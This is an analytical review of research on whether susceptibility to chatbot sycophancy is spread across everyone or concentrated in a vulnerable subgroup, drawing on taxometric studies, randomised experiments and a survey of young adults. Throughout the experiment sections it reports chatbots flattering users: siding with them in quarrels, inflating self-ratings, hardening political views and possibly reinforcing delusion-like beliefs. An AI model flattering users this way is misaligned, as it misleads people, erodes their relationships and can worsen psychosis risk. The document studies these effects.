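Plotting slopes against the risk score may not settle the question, because average slopes would rise gradually whether susceptibility is dimensional or there is a taxon. If there is a taxon, an imperfect score would mix members and non-members, and the share of members would increase with the score.

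The spread of slopes within the top band would be more informative. About 49 of the 305 participants there (16%) would belong to the taxon. If members had slopes of 2 and everyone else had slopes of zero, the band's average would be 0.32. If susceptibility were graded, the average could be the same, but many people would have slopes between zero and 2. Each person's slope, averaged over all three outcomes, would have an error of about 0.43 points, which is small enough to show whether almost nobody fell between those values. If the two groups were only one point apart, the gap would be much less clear, and the conclusion would depend on the taxometric analysis with matched selection.

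The study could not rule out a distinct vulnerable subgroup making up 0.1% of the population. Only about ten of the 10,000 people screened would belong to it, and about five of them would complete the study even if the score worked just as well.

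## What has been found for psychosis proneness and other related traits

Until someone measures slopes in a sample of that kind, the best evidence on how susceptibility is distributed comes from related traits that researchers have already tested. Some of these traits are suspected causes of susceptibility. For example, evidence that the predisposition to psychosis has no natural boundary would weaken the usual version of the taxon hypothesis. Other traits, such as hypnotic suggestibility, are like susceptibility in being tendencies to react to something. Together, the results also show how often psychological differences of any kind form a taxon.

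These findings can't settle the question, because susceptibility to a chatbot may be distributed differently from the trait. If psychosis proneness ran smoothly from 0 to 100, but flattery affected only people who scored 95 or above and shifted them all by the same amount, susceptibility would divide people into two groups even though proneness was graded. Conversely, people high in a trait could form a distinct group, or taxon, yet respond to flattery much as everyone else does.

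### The overall record

Haslam, McGrath and colleagues (2020), in *Dimensions over categories*, gathered 502 taxometric findings from 279 articles. Of the 317 findings with a comparison curve fit index (CCFI), about 76% were clearly dimensional (below 0.45), 17% were clearly categorical (above 0.55) and 8% fell in between. The overall CCFI estimate was 0.40. The averages for mental disorders and related problems (0.42) and for normal psychological differences (0.36) did not differ significantly.

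The conclusions depended heavily on the method. Among the 185 findings without a CCFI, 58% favoured a taxon. After adjusting for topic, Haslam and colleagues found that studies with a CCFI were 4.88 times "more likely" to reach a dimensional conclusion. That figure must be an odds ratio, because 42% of the older findings were dimensional and 4.88 times 42% is more than 100%. Simulations show no significant bias in the CCFI towards either answer, so many of the older taxa were probably spurious. The 17% is also close to the 14% that the earlier review estimated by adjusting older results.

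Small taxa could still have escaped detection. The median sample had about 965 people, so a taxon of 1% would have only about ten members in it. Haslam and colleagues doubt that this explains the shortage of taxa, because larger samples did not yield more of them. Members of a taxon should also be common in clinical samples, yet in studies of mental disorders the average CCFI was almost the same in those samples (0.401) as in community samples (0.410). This is reasonable evidence about conditions that already bring people to clinics, but weaker evidence about a group whose members become ill only when they encounter something new.

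Haslam and colleagues also looked for variables that different research teams had found to be categorical more often than not. Seven of the more than 100 variables in the literature met this standard: biological sex, alcohol use disorder, intermittent explosive disorder (repeated outbursts of anger), problem gambling, autism, suicide risk and paedophilia. Most had only one replication. Autism's place on the list is especially doubtful because Toffalini and colleagues found artificial admixture in autism studies.

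Most of the candidate categories involve a specific behaviour or preference. Haslam and colleagues speculate that such categories may form through learning, as strong motives lead some people to develop differently from everyone else. Compulsive chatbot use fits that description better than psychosis proneness does.

### Meehl's schizotypy taxon

The idea of a distinct group predisposed to psychosis comes mainly from a theory Paul Meehl set out in 1962. According to *Genetics, Cognition, and Neurobiology of Schizotypal Personality*, he proposed that a single gene causes a defect in how nerve cells communicate, that about 10% of people have this defect, and that most of them develop schizotypy, the tendency towards unusual beliefs and perceptions. *History of schizotypy* reports that he thought only carriers of the gene could develop schizophrenia and that most of them never would.

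The psychologist Gordon Claridge proposed that schizotypy is a personality trait on which everyone has a position. Mason (2014), in *The Duality of Schizotypy*, describes Claridge's model as one in which the underlying risk is graded but clinical illness can still involve a discontinuity. Claridge also thought that a highly schizotypal person could be healthy and even benefit from the trait through creativity.

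Early tests favoured Meehl's view that schizotypy is a taxon. In the review by Haslam and colleagues, 29 of the 33 schizotypy findings without a CCFI supported a taxon, but only one of the 11 with a CCFI did, and the average CCFI was 0.39. Haslam and colleagues consider a dimension more likely, though the 95% confidence interval for that average ran from 0.27 to 0.54, so the question is less settled than for most personality traits.

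Genetic research has not supported the single-gene theory. Many genes each appear to add a little to the risk of schizophrenia, as one would expect if the predisposition were graded. A taxon could still have another cause, such as a combination of genes and early experiences that makes some people develop differently.

Some later studies still reported a taxon. *Dimensionality vs taxonicity of schizotypy* (2015) found one that included 38.8% of a sample of 109 psychiatric patients. A year later, 14 people from the schizotypal group and 14 others returned for tests of attention, planning and negative symptoms (such as emotional flatness). The seven who met the criteria for the deficit Meehl had proposed were all from the schizotypal group. However, the original sample was about a third of the usual minimum of 300. The follow-up result would also be unsurprising if the schizotypal group were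 just the upper part of a continuum.

*The Latent Taxonicity of Schizotypy* (2018) studied siblings of people with psychotic disorders. Siblings were more likely to belong to a class with high positive schizotypy (odd beliefs and perceptions) if their family had a greater history of psychotic disorder. A family history of bipolar disorder or drug problems did not predict membership. This is good evidence that schizotypy scores reflect liability to psychosis. It doesn't show that a boundary separates people who have the liability from those who don't, because relatives' scores would also rise with family risk if the liability were graded.

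Mason suggests that the dimensional and categorical views may both be partly right. The evidence for a continuum is stronger for positive features, such as suspicious ideas and hallucination-like experiences, while negative features, such as a reduced ability to feel pleasure, look more categorical. The main worry about chatbots is that they reinforce false beliefs, which belong with the positive features, where the evidence favours a continuum. Mason adds that broad measures of personality tend to produce continua, while narrow measures of symptoms tend to produce categories. Researchers who disagree about the structure of schizotypy may therefore be measuring different things.

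### The psychosis continuum

The psychiatrist Jim van Os and his colleagues have argued that psychotic symptoms lie on a continuum with common experiences, and that a disorder develops when these experiences persist and start to interfere with a person's life. Linscott and van Os (2013), in *An updated and conservative systematic review and meta-analysis of epidemiological evidence on psychotic experiences*, estimated that about 7% of people have had experiences such as hearing voices or feeling persecuted. The experiences went away in about 80% of these people and persisted in about 20%, and about 7% of everyone who had them developed a psychotic disorder.

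A continuum of experiences doesn't rule out separate groups of people. Coughs range continuously from a slight tickle to a violent fit, yet people with tuberculosis have an infection that other people who cough do not. According to Mason, an earlier review by Linscott and van Os similarly concluded that symptoms are continuous with ordinary experience but that the population may contain "two types of people". Much of the taxometric evidence available to them predated routine use of the CCFI.

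*Dimensional psychotic experiences in adolescence* directly tested whether psychotic experiences are graded across the population or mark out a distinct subgroup. It used data from 4,721 sixteen-year-olds in England and Wales, one from each pair in a large twin study. Three indicators covered paranoia, hallucinations and disorganised thinking. The average CCFI was 0.19, which clearly favours a dimension. It rose to 0.33 when the researchers assumed a taxon of 7%, about the share of adolescents thought to have psychotic symptoms. Under that assumption, one of the three procedures, L-Mode, gave an ambiguous 0.41, but its graph still had only one peak.

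This is one of the most useful tests for the question about chatbots because the researchers did not add patients to the sample, and a taxon of 1% would have had about 47 members. But only 47% of the invited families returned data, and psychotic disorders usually begin after 16. The analysis also left out grandiosity, measured with statements such as "I have a special mission", because the researchers kept only the scales that correlated well enough with one another. This omission matters because grandiose beliefs are the ones that flattery would support most directly.

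### Paranoia and hallucinations in samples with patients

*Do paranoid delusions exist on a continuum with subclinical paranoia?* (Elahi, Perez Algorta and colleagues, 2017) combined data from 2,836 people. Most were students, but the sample also included about 200 other adults from the general population, 157 people at high risk of psychosis and about 340 patients with psychotic disorders. Everyone had rated ten statements, such as "There are times when I worry others might be plotting against me."

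The researchers ran three taxometric procedures on two sets of indicators, three single statements and three subscales. They first analysed the students and other adults alone, then added the patients and high-risk people. Adding those groups makes the analysis more likely to find a category, so a dimensional result in the full sample is especially persuasive.

| Procedure and indicators | CCFI without clinical groups | CCFI with clinical groups |
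|---|---|---|
| MAMBAC, single statements | 0.30 | 0.59 |
| MAXEIG, single statements | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| L-Mode, single statements | 0.28 | 0.36 |
| MAMBAC, subscales | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| MAXEIG, subscales | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| L-Mode, subscales | 0.19 | 0.23 |

Eleven of the 12 results favoured a dimension, and the other was ambiguous. All six values rose when the clinical groups were added, as expected from admixture, but none crossed the threshold for a category.

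The groups overlapped a good deal, which probably limited the effect of mixing them, since that effect is strongest when the added cases are all extreme. Average paranoia scores, out of 40, were 8.5 for non-student adults, 14.1 for students, 18.7 for patients and 23.9 for people at high risk. Patients scored lower than the high-risk group partly because many were in remission. The questionnaire omitted ideas of reference (the belief that unrelated events carry a personal meaning), a symptom a chatbot could easily encourage.

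The evidence on hallucinations is less clear. In *Do hallucinations exist on a continuum with subclinical hallucinatory experiences?*, Elahi, Fletcher and colleagues (2025) studied 1,580 non-clinical participants and 290 patients. Three of the six CCFIs were between 0.4 and 0.6, two of them barely above 0.4. The questionnaire scores correlated at only 0.28 with interviewers' ratings of hallucinations, so the questionnaire may have measured vivid daydreams and intrusive thoughts better than the voices patients hear.

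### Whether common odd experiences and delusions differ in kind

Some psychiatrists think that the continuum view has gone too far. The editorial *Why we need more debate* warns that treating all psychotic phenomena as continua "may lead us down a blind alley". One problem is that two people can give the same answer to a question for very different reasons. A teenager may agree with "I need to be on my guard against others" because classmates are bullying them, and someone else because they are certain that the intelligence services have put listening devices in their teeth.

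Kendler, Gallagher and colleagues (1996), in *Lifetime Prevalence, Demographic Risk Factors, and Diagnostic Validity of Nonaffective Psychosis*, reported that 28.4% of participants in an American survey said yes to at least one screening question about psychosis. But clinicians who reviewed the cases estimated that only 0.7% had ever had schizophrenia or a related disorder.

Supporters of the taxon also argue that questionnaires could hide it. Mason explains that, in Meehl's tradition, many people who score high on schizotypy lack the underlying risk and only resemble those who have it. If they greatly outnumbered the true members, they would fill the gap between the groups, and a taxometric analysis of questionnaire scores could show a smooth continuum even though a taxon existed. Questionnaires may also miss the change from suspecting something to being certain of it, which could be what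 distinguishes a delusion from a worry.

Some evidence for a continuum doesn't depend on the shape of questionnaire scores. *Dimensional psychotic experiences in adolescence* cites a study of Turkish adults in which psychotic symptoms rose steadily with family history of psychosis, and a twin study in which genes explained a similar share of the variation in mild and severe symptoms. If most people with mild symptoms only resembled those with severe ones, the genetic influence on their scores should have been different.

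The paranoia questionnaire also seems to measure the severity of paranoia in patients. Among them, its scores correlated at 0.59 with interviewers' ratings of suspiciousness and at 0.42 with their ratings of delusions.

These replies make a graded predisposition more plausible, but they don't show that delusions develop gradually. Mason argues that stress can turn a stable trait into a temporary state that differs in kind from normal experience, and that genes with small individual effects could produce a discontinuity when combined with a harmful environment. Both sides could then be right, one about predisposition and the other about delusion itself. A study of mild belief changes in chatbot users might therefore find a smooth gradient but still predict poorly who would become delusional.

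### Attachment and narcissism

Attachment style and narcissism relate more directly to the ordinary appeal of a flattering chatbot. People with an anxious attachment style worry about rejection and often seek reassurance, while narcissistic people seek admiration. Textbooks often describe both traits as types, such as "avoidant" infants or "narcissists".

Fraley and Spieker (2003) tested the best-known set of types in *Are Infant Attachment Patterns Continuously or Categorically Distributed?*. They analysed how 1,139 fifteen-month-old children behaved when their mothers briefly left the room and came back, and found that the differences were largely continuous. The researchers observed reactions to a staged event, which is closer to measuring susceptibility than using a questionnaire. In *Are Adult Attachment Styles Categorical or Dimensional?*, Fraley, Hudson and colleagues (2015) also found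 continuous differences, both in adults' general attachment style and in their attachment to particular people.

*Are There Such Things as "Narcissists" in Social Psychology?* (Foster and Campbell, 2007) analysed questionnaires from 3,895 people and found that narcissism varies by degree rather than forming a distinct category. In their meta-analysis, Haslam and colleagues also found that personality disorders other than schizotypal were generally dimensional, with an average CCFI of 0.30 (confidence interval 0.25 to 0.36). They see little value in further taxometric studies of personality.

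Psychiatrists sometimes define a high-risk group even when a trait is dimensional. The American diagnostic manual has a label for children with conduct disorder who show little guilt or empathy, partly because these traits predict later crime. In *Dimensional Latent Structure of Callous-Unemotional Traits in German Adolescents*, Kliem, Krieg and colleagues (2021) found that 8.1% of 3,878 ninth-graders met a similar threshold. The traits were still dimensional, with average CCFIs between 0.29 and 0.32 for the full sample.

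### Gaming and gambling

Research on compulsive behaviour is less consistent. In the largest study, Kliem and colleagues surveyed 36,630 German ninth-graders about gaming disorder between 2013 and 2019. The students answered two questions on each of the nine American diagnostic criteria for the disorder, such as preoccupation with games, failed attempts to stop and lying about time spent playing.

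The average CCFI was 0.311, with 0.162 for boys and 0.390 for girls. It fell to 0.175 for the whole sample when Kliem and colleagues used only the four criteria in the World Health Organization's definition. They conclude that any threshold for a diagnosis should depend on consequences such as truancy, because the symptoms have no natural break.

Studies of gambling disagree about whether there is a distinct group. Kliem and colleagues describe a British study that found strong evidence for one on two different questionnaires, and a study of 3,000 South Africans that found modest evidence. *A Taxometric Analysis of Actual Internet Sports Gambling Behavior* (Braverman, LaBrie and Shaffer, 2011) found no distinct group, but it examined how people bet instead of asking them about symptoms. How much people gamble could be graded even if the harm they suffer is not.

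If problem gambling is a taxon and gaming disorder is not, the reason may be that gambling losses create debts, which give people a reason to keep betting. Someone who gets far enough in may find it much harder to stop than someone slightly less involved. Chatbot use could reinforce itself in a similar way if, as Ibrahim and colleagues' work suggests, sycophantic chatbots make human company feel less satisfying. A lonely user would then have a growing reason to return to the chatbot. The possibility of a taxon therefore deserves more attention in research on AI dependence than in research on need for approval.

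### Studies of susceptibility itself

Hypnosis research offers the closest parallel to giving everyone the same amount of sycophancy. In a standard test, the Harvard Group Scale, participants listen to the same hypnotic script and receive 12 suggestions, for example that their outstretched hand is becoming too heavy to hold up. Their score is the number of suggestions they respond to. Most people score in the middle, and fewer respond to nearly all or almost none.

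Findings on hypnotic suggestibility have followed the same course as those on schizotypy. Before the CCFI existed, Oakman and Woody (1996) reported evidence for a distinct type of highly hypnotisable person in *A Taxometric Analysis of Hypnotic Susceptibility*. Reshetnikov and Terhune (2022) used newer methods in *Taxometric Evidence for a Dimensional Latent Structure of Hypnotic Suggestibility* and found that suggestibility is dimensional. The parallel with chatbots is imperfect because people who take a hypnosis test know that someone is trying to influence them.

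Researchers who study environmental sensitivity examine whether some people are more affected than others by their surroundings in general. Psychologists often compare highly sensitive people to orchids, which thrive or wither depending on their care, and less sensitive people to dandelions, which grow almost anywhere. In *Dandelions, tulips and orchids*, Lionetti, Aron and colleagues (2018) asked 906 adults questions such as how easily noise overwhelms them and how deeply art moves them. Using latent class analysis, they classed 31% as orchids, 29% as dandelions and 40% as a middle group they called tulips.

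These groups are the low, medium and high scorers on one general factor, as with the Czech self-esteem profiles, so the percentages do not show that there are three kinds of people. Lionetti and colleagues describe sensitivity as "a continuous and normally distributed trait" along which people fall into three groups. In a separate sample, orchids responded more strongly to an attempt to improve their mood, which is some evidence that the questionnaire predicts real reactions.

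Sensitivity could also help people. Pluess and Boniwell (2015), in *Sensory-Processing Sensitivity predicts treatment response to a school-based depression prevention program*, found that a course for 11-year-old girls in England reduced depression in the more sensitive girls but not in the less sensitive ones. If susceptibility to chatbots partly reflects general sensitivity, the users most harmed by flattery may also benefit most from honest advice.

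Studies of social media come closest to measuring how strongly each person responds. Beyens, Pouwels and colleagues (2020), in *The effect of social media on well-being differs from adolescent to adolescent*, questioned 63 Dutch teenagers six times a day for a week, collecting 2,155 reports. After browsing other people's posts, 46% tended to feel better, 10% worse and 44% no different.

Valkenburg, Beyens and colleagues (2021) ran a larger study, *Social Media Use and Adolescents' Self-Esteem*, with 387 teenagers and 34,930 reports, about 90 each. They expressed the effect on each teenager as a standardised slope, where zero means that self-esteem was unrelated to recent social media use. The slope was between −0.10 and 0.10 for 88% of the teenagers, below −0.10 for 8% and above 0.10 for 4%.

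These percentages could come from a continuous range of susceptibility as well as from a nearly immune majority and a small vulnerable group. The researchers chose the cut-offs of −0.10 and 0.10, and a single bell curve with an average of −0.01 and an SD of 0.063 would produce the same percentages. The most negative slope, −0.31, is further out than such a curve would normally reach, so the harmful side may have a longer tail, but that would still fit a continuous range. In both studies, the teenagers also chose when to use social media, so some of the slopes may reflect how their mood affected their use.

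### What to expect of susceptibility to sycophancy

About one in six of the findings with a comparison curve fit index (CCFI) favoured a taxon, or distinct subgroup, and only seven of more than 100 variables had both independent replications and a majority of findings in favour of one. It is therefore reasonable to expect at first that susceptibility to everyday flattery is graded. The results for attachment, narcissism and hypnotic suggestibility all support this. Many people may still barely react, as in the social media studies, while a minority react much more strongly.

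It is harder to predict whether compulsive use is graded or confined to a subgroup. Gaming disorder seems to vary by degree, but problem gambling may not, and a habit that makes its alternatives less attractive could turn small initial differences between people into distinct groups. Researchers would need to follow users for months to test this, because the groups might not exist at the start.

Predisposition to psychosis is probably a continuum, at least for paranoia and similar beliefs. This weakens the most common argument for a vulnerable taxon but doesn't exclude a very rare taxon. Even in the adolescent study, a group of 0.1% would have had only about five members. A continuum of predisposition also doesn't show whether people become delusional gradually or after crossing some threshold. Researchers should expect to find people at every level of risk and treat any cut-off on a psychosis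 questionnaire as a practical choice until someone shows that the response to a chatbot changes abruptly there.

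## What experiments show about who is affected

Researchers can test the effects of everyday flattery directly by randomly assigning people to chatbots that differ in sycophancy. Nearly all such experiments gave each participant only one kind of chatbot, so they can't measure how much each person's response changes with sycophancy. Their averages and moderator tests still narrow down who could have been affected.

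### Feeling in the right after a quarrel

Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 American adults. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. In one dispute, someone shares the news of their wife's pregnancy at a family Christmas, three weeks after a sister-in-law's miscarriage. In all four, forum users had judged the poster to be in the wrong, but GPT-4o had sided with the poster. Each participant read either GPT-4o's supportive reply or a version rewritten to agree with the forum users.

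In the third experiment, participants discussed a quarrel from their own lives over eight rounds of live chat. One version of GPT-4o was told to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other was told to treat them as the opposite. Both were polite and empathetic.

Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how right they had been and how willing they were to make amends. The table shows how much higher or lower the ratings were with the sycophantic version.

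| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or machine-like tone | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 |
| Real quarrel, live chat | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 |

Neither the tone nor the label changed these effects significantly. People trusted a reply less if they thought it came from an AI, but it influenced them about as much. The replies affected what participants wrote to the other person in the dispute as well as their ratings. After the disapproving reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% after the sycophantic one.

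The experiments had no neutral chatbot, so the 1.03 points are the difference between hearing that you were right and hearing that you were wrong. Some of this may come from disapproval making people doubt themselves. Cheng and colleagues tried neutral replies, but found that people often took them as approval.

### How many people must have been affected

A rating on a scale from 1 to 7 can rise by at most 6 points, so an average rise of 1.03 means that ratings rose for at least 1.03 / 6, or 17%, of participants. If flattery lowered some people's ratings, the share whose ratings rose must be larger. With an average rise of 0.81, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval, the minimum would be 14%.

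The 17% is a minimum that assumes everyone affected moved from 1 to 7. It would be higher if people could not shift that far.

| Largest shift by any one person | Imagined dispute, first experiment | Imagined dispute, second experiment | Real quarrel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 points | 35% | 26% | 17% |
| 4 points | 52% | 39% | 26% |
| 2 points | impossible | 78% | 52% |

The starting ratings also suggest a higher figure. After talking to the disapproving chatbot, participants rated themselves at about 4.1 on average, so their ratings could rise by only 2.9 points on average. If the people affected had typical starting ratings, at least 36% of participants must have been affected.

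The same calculation gives a minimum share of people affected of only 8% for willingness to make amends in the real quarrels. For the letters, the minimum is 25%. Each letter either contains an apology or admission of fault or it doesn't, so the minimum equals the difference between the two groups, which was 25 percentage points.

These figures rule out a group of 1% accounting for the whole effect on judgements about quarrels. The effect could still be confined to a much larger group, such as a third of the population, with everyone else immune. There could also be a small group with extreme reactions on top of a general effect. For example, if 99% of people shifted by 0.98 points and 1% shifted by 6, the average would still be 1.03.

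### Does it follow that almost anyone is susceptible?

Cheng and colleagues concluded that "almost anyone" can be susceptible because the effects held up when they took participants' traits into account. Adding traits as control variables left the average effect nearly unchanged, but random assignment should produce that result whether the effect was spread evenly or concentrated in a few people. They also tested for moderators, which is more relevant because it checks whether the effect was larger for some kinds of people.

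In the second experiment, sycophancy had a larger effect on both judgements among people who considered the adviser more objective. But participants rated the adviser only after reading its reply, so some may have called it objective because it had persuaded them. Perceived objectivity is therefore not a trait that could identify susceptible people in advance.

Attitudes to AI are closer to a trait people had before the experiment. In the first experiment, sycophantic AI had a larger effect on how much participants felt they were in the right if they viewed AI more favourably, by about 0.3 points for each extra point on the attitude scale. According to the preprint by Cheng and colleagues, this pattern did not recur in the live chats.

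In the preprint's supplementary results, the pattern for willingness to make amends is more consistent. For each extra point of favourable attitudes towards AI, sycophancy reduced willingness by a further 0.21 points in the imagined disputes and 0.20 in the live chats. Neither result was significant after correction for multiple tests, but they are almost identical and come from different participants. Pooling them gives an estimate of −0.20 with a standard error of 0.055, a result that would arise by chance about once in 5,000 tries. Because the preprint covers roughly 130 combinations of traits and outcomes, even a pattern this strong could be a coincidence, but it is worth testing separately. If it holds up, susceptibility rises with how favourably people view AI.

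No trait significantly moderated the effect on trust in the chatbot or on the wish to use it again. However, a non-significant moderator doesn't show that everyone responds alike. In the live chats, the average effect on wanting to use the chatbot again was 0.61 points, and the estimated effect was 0.58 points smaller for men than for women. This implies effects of about 0.9 points for women and 0.3 for men, yet the difference was not significant after correction. Like most trials, these experiments were too small to detect such differences reliably.

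A moderator test can also miss a small group because it estimates a steady change across the range of a trait. Suppose the most neurotic 1% of people shifted by 5 points and everyone else by 1. A sample of 800 would contain about eight people from that 1%, roughly four with each chatbot, and they would hardly affect the estimated trend.

The traits in the preprint were age, gender, ethnicity, broad personality traits, and experience of and attitudes to AI. They did not include psychosis proneness, loneliness or need for approval, so the experiments did not compare people whom clinicians would usually call vulnerable with others. The live-chat sample was also selective, because Cheng and colleagues wanted people who had experienced something "very similar" to one of four example quarrels and turned away 881 of 1,713 recruits.

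The experiments show that susceptibility to this mild effect is common, but they don't show that it extends to "almost anyone". The data can't rule out that most participants in the live chats were unaffected, and it is quite possible that half were. The unaffected share is unlikely to be as high as 83%, because the other 17% would then have had to move from one end of the scale to the other.

### Flattery compared with neutrality

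Ibrahim and colleagues included a neutral chatbot, which the quarrel experiments lacked. To produce its replies, they had a model write a reply and then removed any validating language in a second step. Comparing against this chatbot isolates the effect of affirmation, and the effects were smaller than in the quarrel experiments.

In one experiment, 592 people discussed a personal problem with a sycophantic or neutral chatbot, then predicted how a conversation about it with someone close to them would go. Those who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot expected to need slightly more effort (0.18 standard deviations) to make themselves understood. They also felt more strongly that they had already talked the problem through enough.

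The three-week trial had 1,364 participants, including a group who used no chatbot. Compared with the neutral group, people with the sycophantic chatbot became more inclined to seek advice from it relative to friends and family. They also rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. They spent about as much time with other people, and the two groups did not differ significantly in intellectual humility or in how well they felt other people understood them.

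In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, a single sycophantic conversation about a conflict did not make participants blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a neutral conversation did. This suggests that disapproval may have produced part of the large effects in the quarrel experiments, though blaming someone else is not quite the same as feeling in the right.

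Ibrahim and colleagues describe their results as effects on "the median user", but an average difference of 0.19 points doesn't show that the median person changed. By the same calculation as before, as few as 3% of participants could have produced it, although a small shift in nearly everyone is more plausible.

In the three-week trial, moderator tests planned in advance showed no significant differences in the effects on the main outcomes by the strength of people's social networks, their agreeableness or their prior trust in AI advice. If an average effect of 0.2 SDs had come entirely from the half of participants with weaker social networks, a trial of this size would have had about a three-in-four chance of detecting the difference. If the effect had been twice as large in that half as in the other, the chance would have been only about one in seven. The results therefore count against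 the idea that only isolated people are affected, but they are compatible with a moderate gradient.

In the test where 500 people tried sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots, the 54.6% who chose the sycophantic one tended to say it understood them best. They were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice. People who like flattery will probably seek out more of it, so these preferences affect exposure, but they don't show who is susceptible. Someone might choose the challenging chatbot because they know how easily praise sways them.

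### Political opinions, writing and everyday decisions

Rathje and colleagues ran three experiments on political opinions with a total of 3,285 Americans. The first covered gun control, and the second added abortion, immigration and healthcare. In *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*, Hedrih (2026) reports that sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while disagreeable ones did the reverse. Sycophantic chatbots also led people to rate themselves further above average on desirable traits. Participants tended to see the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased, so people may not notice flattery well enough to resist it.

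The effects depended on how strongly the researchers had instructed the chatbot to flatter. Conlon and Schwardmann point out that standard models had no effect on political attitudes in these experiments. A person could therefore appear immune to the level of sycophancy in an ordinary product but susceptible to a higher level.

On other tasks, sycophancy has had little or no average effect. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) randomly assigned people to one of four versions of the same model: objective, ordinary, mildly sycophantic or strongly sycophantic. In one study, 200 people discussed content moderation on social media, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics. They changed their opinion ratings after 36% to 39% of discussions, whichever version they used. In the other study, 198 people revised two emails using the chatbot's feedback, and the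 quality of the final drafts did not differ significantly between versions.

The objective version had a clearer effect on people's confidence, which fell after 13.9% of discussions with that version and 3.6% of those with the ordinary one. However, the evidence for a difference between the four versions was borderline after correction for multiple tests. Participants also found the objective version less respectful and less satisfying. The ordinary version was already fairly sycophantic, agreeing with users' stated views 72% of the time on one benchmark. Adding flattery may therefore have had little further effect, whereas removing it exposed people to criticism they would not otherwise have received.

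The opinion study had about 50 people per version, too few to detect a rare group that reacted strongly. It suggests that a short discussion of a familiar policy question is a poor setting for finding susceptible people. Even with the objective chatbot, about a third of discussions changed people's ratings, so a count of everyone whose opinion changed would mostly include people whose opinion would have changed anyway.

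Experts have tended to overestimate how far ordinary sycophantic advice pushes people towards what they already favoured. Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers to predict the results of their experiment on economic and social decisions. Most (82.3%) expected the ordinary chatbot to push people with opposite leanings further apart, but it brought them closer together. The more sycophantic version weakened that effect, so flattery did influence participants, but their decisions were still no further apart than without AI.

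Experience with AI may partly explain who resists sycophancy. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that regular users may have learned to discount flattery. In the imagined disputes in the preprint by Cheng and colleagues, sycophancy reduced willingness to make amends less among people with more experience of AI, though this difference was not significant after correction. Favourable attitudes to AI and experience with it could therefore have opposite effects on susceptibility, even though the same people often have both. A study that combined them into a single measure of enthusiasm for AI might find no moderating effect.

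Although it had 981 participants, the four-week trial by Fang and colleagues provides limited evidence about susceptibility because it compared text with voice and different conversation topics, not different levels of sycophancy. The trial also linked heavy use to loneliness, but heavy use reflects how much people were exposed to the chatbot, not how strongly they responded to it.

### Young adults at risk of psychosis

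The experiments leave out the people most often discussed in the hypothesis that susceptibility is confined to a vulnerable subgroup. In *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, Diel, Torous and colleagues (2026) found 119 articles on such harms, but only seven were mainly about AI and psychosis. They describe that part of the literature as heavily conceptual and hypothetical.

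*Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences*, by Buck and Maheux, provides some of the few numbers available. In July 2025, they surveyed Americans aged 18 to 25 through the online panel Prolific. Of the 952 people in the final sample, 846 had used generative AI. They measured psychosis risk with the brief Prodromal Questionnaire, which asks about 21 unusual experiences and how distressing each one is. Following earlier research, they counted a distress score of 20 or more as elevated risk, which is a reason for a clinical assessment but not a diagnosis. Among the AI users, 28% scored that high.

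The researchers wrote the second scale, the Generative AI Aberrant Thoughts and Experiences Scale, themselves. It has 16 statements, such as "AI communicates things to me that only I can understand", each rated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Total scores can range from 16 to 80. The average was 36.2 in the elevated-risk group and 26.4 in the low-risk group, so even elevated-risk users leaned towards disagreeing with the statements on average.

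Delusion-like experiences were more common among people above the cut-off, but many people below it reported them too. A quarter of the elevated-risk group (61 people) agreed with the statement about private communications, compared with 7.6% of the low-risk group (46 people). Because the low-risk group was much larger, it contained 43% of everyone who agreed.

People with no unusual beliefs may also agree with some of the statements. One is that AI interacts with the person in a special way because of who they are, which is partly true of chatbots that remember their users. The most popular statement in both groups, that AI is essentially an attempt by the powerful to control the world, could be a political opinion.

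### Why the correlations do not reveal a boundary

The two scales correlated at 0.40 across all AI users, 0.28 in the elevated-risk group and 0.11 in the low-risk group. A steady relationship can produce these correlations, so they don't establish that psychosis risk matters only above the cut-off.

Splitting a sample by risk score usually lowers the correlation on both sides, because each group contains a narrower range of risk. The range is especially narrow in the low-risk group, whose scores can run only from 0 to 19. Within a group,

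correlation = slope × SD of risk scores / SD of delusion-like scores

Suppose delusion-like scores rise by 0.25 points for every point of risk, with no change at the cut-off. Buck and Maheux report that delusion-like scores had an SD of 10.33 in the low-risk group and 14.74 in the elevated-risk group. If risk scores had SDs of 5 and 15, which would fit the figures for the whole sample, the correlations would be

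- low risk: 0.25 × 5 / 10.33 = 0.12
- elevated risk: 0.25 × 15 / 14.74 = 0.25

These are close to the published 0.11 and 0.28, although the slope is the same in both groups.

Both correlations were reliably above zero, which favours a gradient on each side of a risk score of 20. In the simplest case of a real boundary there, with one underlying tendency shared by everyone below it and another by everyone above, risk scores would predict nothing further within either group, and both correlations would be near zero. There could still be a boundary at a much higher score, or one that the questionnaire measures poorly. A plot of delusion-like scores against the full range of risk scores would be more informative than any pair of correlations, because it would show whether delusion-like scores jump, bend or rise steadily.

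### Why a survey cannot show susceptibility

The survey recorded people's experiences, not how they responded to a given amount of flattery, so even a sharp jump in the data would not show that sycophancy affects one group more than others.

The groups also differed in exposure. Elevated-risk users were more than twice as likely to use chatbots several times a day (22.0% compared with 9.9%) and to regard a chatbot as a therapist (46.5% compared with 22.0%). If every conversation had the same small effect on everyone, heavier users would still have more delusion-like experiences involving AI.

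Chatbots may not have caused the beliefs. Someone who already thinks that neighbours are spying on them may ask a chatbot about it, and someone who distrusts technology in general may distrust AI too. The two questionnaires cover similar kinds of suspicion, so some correlation is almost inevitable. Buck and Maheux do not claim that the conversations did harm, and they note that a chatbot could also help by gently questioning a belief or encouraging someone to seek treatment.

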